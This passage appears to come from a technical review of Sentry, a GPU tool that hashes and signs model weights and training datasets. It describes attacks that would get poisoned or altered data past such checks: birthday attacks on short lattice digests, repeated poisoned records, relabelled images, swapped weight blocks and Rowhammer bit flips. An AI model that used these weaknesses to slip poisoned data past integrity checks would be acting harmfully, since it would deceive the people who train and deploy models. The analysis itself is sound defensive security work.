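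PyTorch puts each layer's weights wherever it finds free GPU memory, so the layers lie scattered. Sentry has three ways to deal with this:

| Method | What Sentry does | Extra memory for GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Coalesced | Copies all the layers into one continuous stretch, then hashes it | 8,623 MB |
| Per-layer | Builds a tree for each layer, then combines their digests | 54 MB |
| In-place | Uses a lookup table to find each block where it lies | 54 MB |

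The in-place method is usually the fastest. The coalesced method needs room for a second copy of the model, so it cannot work if the model fills more than half the GPU's memory.

The per-layer method is usually the slowest, but it gives a digest for every layer as well as one for the whole model. If someone adapts a model by retraining only a few layers, a consumer can still confirm that the other layers match the original producer's digests.

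The digests go into a signed record with the same outer layers as an OMS signature. The record is 558 bytes with a single digest and about 295 kilobytes with a digest for each of the 932 layers of ResNet152, an image-recognition model.

### Adding hashes together

A Merkle tree's root depends on the order of the blocks, which is inconvenient for training data that a program shuffles. For datasets, Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the records:

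```
LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = (h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ)) mod q
```

Here *h* is an ordinary hash function, and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *q*.

Suppose *q* is 16 and two records have the hashes 5 and 14. Their sum is 19, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 16, so the digest is 3 whichever record comes first. To delete the second record, the producer subtracts 14 from 3. That gives −11, and adding 16 gives 5, the digest of the first record alone. To correct a record, the producer subtracts the old hash and adds the new one. This takes two hashes however large the dataset is, while a Merkle tree over a million records needs 21.

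With only 16 possible digests, one altered dataset in 16 would match by chance. Real versions use long lists of numbers and add them position by position. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* describes a version with a two-kilobyte digest, which holds 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each, so *q* is 65,536.

SHA-256 needs only 32 bytes, but a sum needs more because it is easier to attack. An attacker can prepare many slightly different versions of each record and search for a combination with the right total. This is called the generalized birthday attack, and the Ethereum Foundation explains how it works. For a digest of *n* bits, it takes about 2^(n/3) steps with four lists of candidates, and more lists make it faster. The usual estimate for 2^a lists is 2^(a + n/(a+1)) steps. *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State* (Prumo, Cesena and colleagues, 2024) specifies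 a lattice hash for the blockchain Solana and uses 2,048 bytes so that any attack would take about 2^128 steps.

Sentry's 64-byte lattice digest is probably too short. If an attacker can vary 32,768 (2^15) records, matching a signed digest would take an estimated 2^47 steps, or about 140 trillion. A well-equipped attacker could manage that, although the search would also need terabytes of memory. CIFAR10, one of the datasets in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, has 50,000 training images. The attacker could replace 17,000 of them and make tiny changes to the rest until the total matched the signed digest. With a 2,048-byte digest, the same attack would take 2^1039 steps.

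Sentry can also use the lattice hash for models, where order matters. Swapping two blocks of weights could ruin a model without changing the sum of the hashes, so each block's hash has to include its position. The hashes of "1, A" and "2, B" then add up to a different total from those of "1, B" and "2, A". Gan and Ghodsi write that Sentry includes each block's index, but their printed algorithm for the per-layer method includes only the layer's number, which would let an attacker swap blocks within a layer.

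An attacker can also add a poisoned record undetected by repeating it enough times. In the toy example, the hashes of 16 copies of any record add up to a multiple of 16, so they leave the digest unchanged. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker would need 65,536 copies. To prevent this, the producer can hash a unique, permanent ID with each record, and the consumer can reject any ID that appears twice. The records can still be shuffled because each ID stays with its record. Gan and Ghodsi do not describe such IDs.

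### Shuffled records from several producers

A company may train on several datasets at once, each with its own producer and signature. After shuffling, every batch contains records from many of them. Sentry handles this as follows:

1. Each producer hashes every record, adds up the hashes and signs the total.
2. The consumer's copy of each record carries a label for its source.
3. As each batch reaches the GPU, Sentry hashes its records, groups the hashes by source and adds them to a running total for that source.
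4. After the last batch, Sentry compares each total with the one that producer signed.

The hash covers the decoded data, such as the pixels of an image, so repacking the files doesn't cause a false alarm.

The drawback is that the result comes only at the end. By then the model has trained on any poisoned records, and the consumer has to throw away the training run or go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the records were customers' questions, the model has already answered them. A signed list with a digest for each record would let the consumer reject a bad record before using it. Gan and Ghodsi calculate that such a list would add 6.5% to the storage for CIFAR10 and 5% for HellaSwag, a collection of text questions.

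As described, the check also leaves out the labels. For CIFAR10, Sentry hashes 3,072 bytes per record, exactly the size of the image. An attacker could therefore relabel every image without changing the digest, unless the producer includes the label in the hash.

### What the experiments measured

Gan and Ghodsi ran most of their tests on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They compared it with a 64-core AMD processor running Python's standard hashing library, which processes the data sequentially on one core. They used the image-recognition models ResNet152 and VGG19 and the language models BERT, GPT2 and GPT2-XL.

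| Task | Speedup over the CPU |
|---|---|
| Hashing a model with SHA-256 | 1.1 to 30 times |
| The same on an A100, a data-centre GPU | Up to 52 times |
| Hashing a model with SHA-3 | Up to 269 times |
| Hashing a model with the lattice hash | 5 to 500 times |
| Authenticating a dataset | Up to 180 times |
| Loading, authenticating and preparing CIFAR10 | Up to 27 times |
| Loading, authenticating and preparing HellaSwag | Up to 10 times |

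The headline figure of 269 is for SHA-3, which is slow on CPUs. Most producers sign with SHA-256, and modern CPUs have special instructions for it, so the gain for SHA-256 is much smaller. Gan and Ghodsi compared the lattice hash with a CPU version they wrote themselves, since Sigstore has none.

The figure of 180 covers only the authentication step. The gains for the whole data pipeline are smaller and come partly from moving other work, such as cropping and rotating images, to the GPU.

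With batches of 32 records, Sentry's authentication took 13% of the pipeline's time for CIFAR10 and 5% for HellaSwag, compared with 41% and 76% on the CPU. With batches of 512, the shares were 15% and 7%, which Gan and Ghodsi describe as a fall, although both are higher than Sentry's shares with batches of 32. These percentages exclude the training computation, so authentication should slow a whole training run by less. Raising the number of sources from 1 to 128 added 15% to the authentication time, and checking all 128 signatures took 128 milliseconds.

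The design is partly motivated by GPUDirect's direct path from storage to GPU memory, but the tests ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still sends data through the CPU's memory. Loading took up to 84% of the pipeline's time, so a system using the direct path might be considerably faster, and hashing would then make up a larger share of the total time.

### A stronger baseline

A CPU with 64 cores can hash data much faster than one core running SHA-3. BLAKE3 (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020), an option in the model-signing library, hashes one-kilobyte chunks separately and combines the results in a tree, much as Sentry does. On a server with 48 Intel cores, its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of threads up to 16, after which memory bandwidth became the limit.

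At its fastest, BLAKE3 needed about 0.55 processor cycles per byte on one core. At three billion cycles per second, that core would hash GPT2-XL's 8.6 gigabytes in about 1.6 seconds, and 16 threads would take roughly 0.1 seconds. If the 26-second baseline was for SHA-3, Sentry's time is about the same, since dividing 26 seconds by 269 also gives about 0.1 seconds.

This comparison is rough because the processors differ and both figures leave out reading the file from disk. But it suggests that most of the 269-fold speedup comes from the choice of baseline. A consumer whose files pass through main memory anyway may gain little speed from Sentry. The better reason to hash on the GPU is that the check covers the copy of the weights that the GPU will use.

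### What Sentry has to trust

Sentry is designed to detect changes made at a hub, in transit or on the consumer's disk. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the machines that sign and verify are secure, and that consumers can trust the system that links keys to identities. This is a large assumption for a tool meant partly to stop insiders. The CPU still starts each GPU task and acts on the result, so someone who controls the machine can skip the check or report that it passed.

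Special hardware could relax this assumption. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can isolate a computation from the rest of the machine, and Gan and Ghodsi suggest combining this with Sentry. Spoczynski and Melara object that Sentry does not prove that the check itself ran correctly. They propose hashing on the GPU inside a protected environment that can provide that proof, but their design depends on future Intel hardware, and their performance section contains no measurements. Their sample code also has the vulnerability they set out to remove. It reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads.

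When a producer signs a model, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory and makes the signature there, which takes about 9 milliseconds. This exposes the key in one more place and rules out hardware tokens, which never release their keys. Since the digest is at most 64 bytes, Sentry could just as well send it back to the CPU and sign it there, which would avoid both problems.

Weights can also change after the check. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on the A6000, the GPU in most of Gan and Ghodsi's tests, and reduced models' accuracy by up to 80%. Error-correcting memory could stop the early attacks, but *GPUThor* (2026) describes stronger attacks on GPUs that have it. Sentry could detect flipped bits if the consumer repeated the check while the model was running, whereas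 hashing the file on disk again would not reveal them.

### Tensors in memory and files on disk

Sentry hashes the tensors in memory, while OMS hashes files, so the two digests respond to different changes:

| Change | Digest of the files | Digest of the tensors in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Someone re-saves the weights with a different header | Changes | Stays the same |
| Someone edits the chat template | Changes | Stays the same |
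| The loader converts 32-bit weights to 16 bits | Stays the same | Changes |
| Bits flip in GPU memory | Stays the same | Changes |

Sentry's model digest also depends on the order in which PyTorch lists the layers, and the published algorithms do not hash the layers' names, types or shapes. An attacker can therefore swap two names in the file undetected if a program hashes the layers in the order they come from the file. The swap does change the digest if the program hashes the layers as the finished model lists them, because the model's code fixes that order. The tensor-level digest described earlier avoids the problem because it includes the names.

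A consumer therefore cannot check an ordinary OMS signature against tensors in GPU memory, or a Sentry signature against a file's SHA-256 digest. A producer who wants to support both checks has to sign both digests and state the block size, hash function and number type for the tensors.

If the producer has signed only the files, the consumer can check them on a trusted machine, load them, compute the tensor digest and sign it with their own key. Sentry can then compare the model with that signed digest on later loads. This also works across different hardware. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types of GPU, and the same calculation can run on a CPU.

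The consumer still has to check a pickle checkpoint before every load, because Sentry can hash the tensors only after the pickle has run. If the model is in safetensors format, the consumer can load the file first and check the tensors before running the model.
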